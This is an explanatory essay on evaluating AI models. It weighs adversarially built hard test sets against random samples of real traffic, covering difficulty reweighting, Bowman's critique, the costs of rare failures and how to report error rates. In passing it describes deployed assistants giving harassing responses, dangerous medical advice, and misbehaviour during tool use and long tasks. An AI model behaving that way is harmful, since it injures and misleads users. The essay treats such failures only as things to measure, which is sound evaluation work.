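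The formula also applies only if builders remove whole questions. HellaSwag replaced wrong answer options within questions, and a model's choice depends on all the options together. The model's accuracy on the original questions is therefore not a weighted average of its accuracy on two sets of options, and results with the easy options alone would not be enough to calculate the true gap.

### Recovering the everyday score

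Scores on some hard sets can be corrected to estimate the everyday error rate. *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) applies the formula for shares and error rates, treating each level of difficulty as a type. It defines an image's difficulty as the average error rate of a collection of earlier models on that image.

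Researchers built hard sets from standard image collections such as CIFAR10, which has 60,000 small images in ten classes. Half of each hard set was a random sample, and the other half was the hardest of the remaining images. They trained a network on part of the hard set, tested it on another part and measured its accuracy at each of five difficulty levels. Then they averaged these accuracies, weighting each level by its share of the original collection.

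| Network and images | Score on the hard set | Recovered estimate | Actual score on the original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, CIFAR10 | 69.1% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| Simple network, CIFAR10 | 26.6% | 33.6% | 33.8% |
| Simple network, clothing images, equal classes | 65.4% | 78.8% | 75.0% |

In the first two rows, the method recovers nearly all of the difference without using the network's results on the original images. In the last row, it is off by almost four points. For that row, the researchers had put equal numbers of each class in the difficult half, so the images at a given level were no longer typical of that level.

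For most benchmarks built from model failures, it is hard to recover the everyday error rate by weighting the score at each difficulty level by that level's share of the original collection. If a filter keeps only the items that a model gets wrong, that model scores zero at every level, so its weighted score is zero whatever the weights. When people write new questions to fool a model, there may be no original collection from which to calculate the shares.

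Benchmark builders have to plan for the correction by drawing hard items at random within each difficulty level and recording each level's share of the original data. Weighted active testing relies on the same idea. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues also recommend publishing accuracy at every difficulty level, because a single average can hide that a model has improved on hard items and got worse on easy ones.

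### Bowman's case against hard test sets

Bowman and Dahl objected that anyone can build a benchmark from a model's errors. Bowman made this part of a broader argument in the talk *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, calling the approach "unfixably broken" as a way to make test sets. The criticism applies to datasets built entirely from examples that a specific system fails, not to contrast sets written without consulting a model.

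A benchmark should measure how well models do a particular task, in a particular variety of language and on particular subjects. That requires broad coverage, items that isolate the necessary skills, and no shortcuts that let bad models score well. Making a test harder does not necessarily improve any of these, but it does guarantee low scores for current models, which hides the test's flaws. For example, BERT scored at chance on the video questions in the first filtered version of HellaSwag partly because many of the questions were bad.

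Bowman also objects that what the test covers depends on the weaknesses of the model that workers try to fool, whereas researchers would normally choose which skills to include and how much weight each one gets. In Kaushik and colleagues' study, workers trying to fool a model asked a third as many "when" questions as people who wrote without one. A test made of the first group's questions would give little evidence of how well a model handles dates, even if half its users ask about them.

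Bowman argues that such tests can't compare models fairly, citing the damage to rankings that Phang and colleagues measured. Bowman's separate argument about the score itself would hold even if the tests disadvantaged every model equally. Someone could also build a test from people's errors or debatable judgements. A careful reader who misjudges one film review in a hundred would score 0% on a test containing only the misjudged reviews, but that score wouldn't show that the reader can't understand English.

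Human scores don't fully resolve this problem. People did far better on AdversarialQA than the models its question writers were trying to fool, but the writers weren't trying to fool people. Bowman adds that the interfaces used to write questions make it easy to decide doubtful cases against the model. If a question has two defensible answers, a writer who sees the model choose one can mark the other as correct.

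Bowman's last concern is that readers who take a low score on an adversarial test as a measure of ability will believe models are weaker than they are, which he calls underclaiming. This can do harm even if it discourages companies from using unreliable systems. Companies that see their systems working better than researchers say may stop listening to researchers' other warnings. Underclaiming also makes it harder to take seriously the effects of much stronger systems, such as mass unemployment or large-scale surveillance, and Bowman argues that preparation for these has to start long before they arrive.

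The first scores on Humanity's Last Exam were all below 10%, but scores then rose rapidly. Someone who had taken those first scores as a general measure of expert knowledge would have been badly unprepared for the following year's models.

These arguments are convincing about the percentage score on a test made from one model's failures, but they don't show that the failures are uninformative. Bowman recommends the method for analysing models, considers it promising for collecting training data, and accepts it for comparing the robustness of a known group of models. For benchmarks, the recommended alternative is to decide which language and subjects matter, hire careful workers to collect a representative sample, and check it thoroughly. This is slower but need not be prohibitively expensive, because benchmarks no longer need to come with a large training set now that models are pretrained.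 Small test sets are also safer now that tuning a model's training settings matters much less. Another suggestion is to keep questions that unqualified people get wrong, so that no model's weaknesses shape the test.

### The reply from costly failures

Kiela and colleagues had already defended hard examples on the grounds that average performance is the wrong thing to measure when failures are costly. The formula for overall error makes this precise if each type of failure also has a cost:

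expected harm = sum over all types of (share × error rate × cost of an error)

Suppose that in a million turns, an assistant makes 10,000 factual slips that each waste a minute, and gives 20 pieces of dangerous medical advice that each do as much harm as 10,000 wasted minutes. The dangerous advice accounts for 0.2% of the errors but 95% of the harm. A developer who looked only at the everyday error rate would hardly notice if this advice became twice as common, since the total number of errors would rise from 10,020 to 10,040.

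This is a good reason to search for such failures, and a random sample is a poor way to find them. But to decide whether this problem or another one comes first, the developer still needs to know how often users ask the dangerous questions, and the hard set can't show that. Kiela and colleagues wanted to test every new model on good conventional tests as well as hard examples. They and Bowman largely agree on using both kinds of data, but disagree over whether the hard half should be a benchmark with a headline score.

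### What natural samples miss

A random sample can easily miss a rare failure. If a failure occurs at rate p, the chance that n independent draws all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n. After 3,000 responses without a failure, the true rate could be as high as 0.1%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service that produces a million responses a day would have up to 1,000 failures daily.

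Larger samples make rare failures easier to detect, but even a very large sample can miss them. OpenAI says in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that its simulations can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI therefore describes the method as an addition to adversarial tests, not a replacement for them.

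At such low rates, small grading mistakes also matter. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless response in 2,000, those false alarms would make up 0.05% of all turns, almost as much as the harassment estimate for GPT-5.5. A grader that is accurate enough for a hard set, where a fifth of the responses may be unsafe, can therefore be too inaccurate for ordinary traffic. Checking the flagged responses by hand corrects the false alarms but not the failures that the grader missed.

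The best natural samples are also private. Even OpenAI's sample covered only part of its traffic, because it left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed the company to use their data. Outsiders have access to much less data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute called WildChat, a million conversations that volunteers had with older versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024.

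Williams and colleagues report that forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They are therefore useful to an outside auditor who has no better data, at least for ordinary chat. Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors for misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks, which hardly appear in the old WildChat conversations.

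Traffic also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those weeks. An everyday error rate should therefore be reported with its date, and a difference between two models measured in different months may be due to the season or the news.

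Drift in what users ask for can hide a model's weaknesses. As Bowman and Dahl noted, people ask a product what they believe it can handle. Suppose 2% of requests to an assistant are for legal translations, and it gets 40% of them wrong. These errors make up 0.8% of all requests. If most of the disappointed users give up and the share of legal translations falls to 0.2%, the errors fall to 0.08% of all requests, even though the model has not improved. When a later model does improve, users may return with harder documents, and the everyday error rate may go up. A fixed set of hard legal translations would show both the original weakness and the later improvement.

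### Reporting the two together

A developer with both kinds of result should publish both for the same types of failure, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5, and should not average them into one score. The developer should also state the unit for each figure, because rates per turn, per conversation and per selected prompt can differ enormously. For the everyday rate, readers also need the dates of the sample, what the developer left out of it, and a margin of error. If the sample contained no failures, an upper limit of 3 ÷ n, where n is the sample size, tells readers more than a rate of zero.

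Readers need to know which models' failures went into the hard set, when they were added, and what share of the original pool survived. With that share, they can use Li's formula to see how small a difference on the excluded items would reverse a ranking. Scoring every model on a random sample of the excluded items would show directly whether the ranking reverses. The sample could be fairly small when one model is clearly ahead, but it would have to be large to detect a difference of 0.2 points.

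A forecast becomes much more credible if the developer later publishes the real rate, including for the categories where the forecast was wrong. Without OpenAI's follow-up on GPT-5.4, nobody outside the company would know that its harassment forecast had been too low by a factor of 1.7.

A full report on the film-review classifier could be short: "On 10,000 random reviews posted in March, the new version was wrong on 1.0% (95% interval 0.8% to 1.2%). On 500 reviews that the previous version had misjudged, it was wrong on 34%. About 1% of the random reviews were ironic, and it was wrong on a third of those." A website owner could use the first sentence to estimate how many corrections to expect each day. An engineer could learn from the other two that the update had fixed about two thirds of the old mistakes and that irony was still a problem. To find out whether the update had also introduced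 new mistakes, the engineer would have to run the old version on the same 10,000 random reviews.
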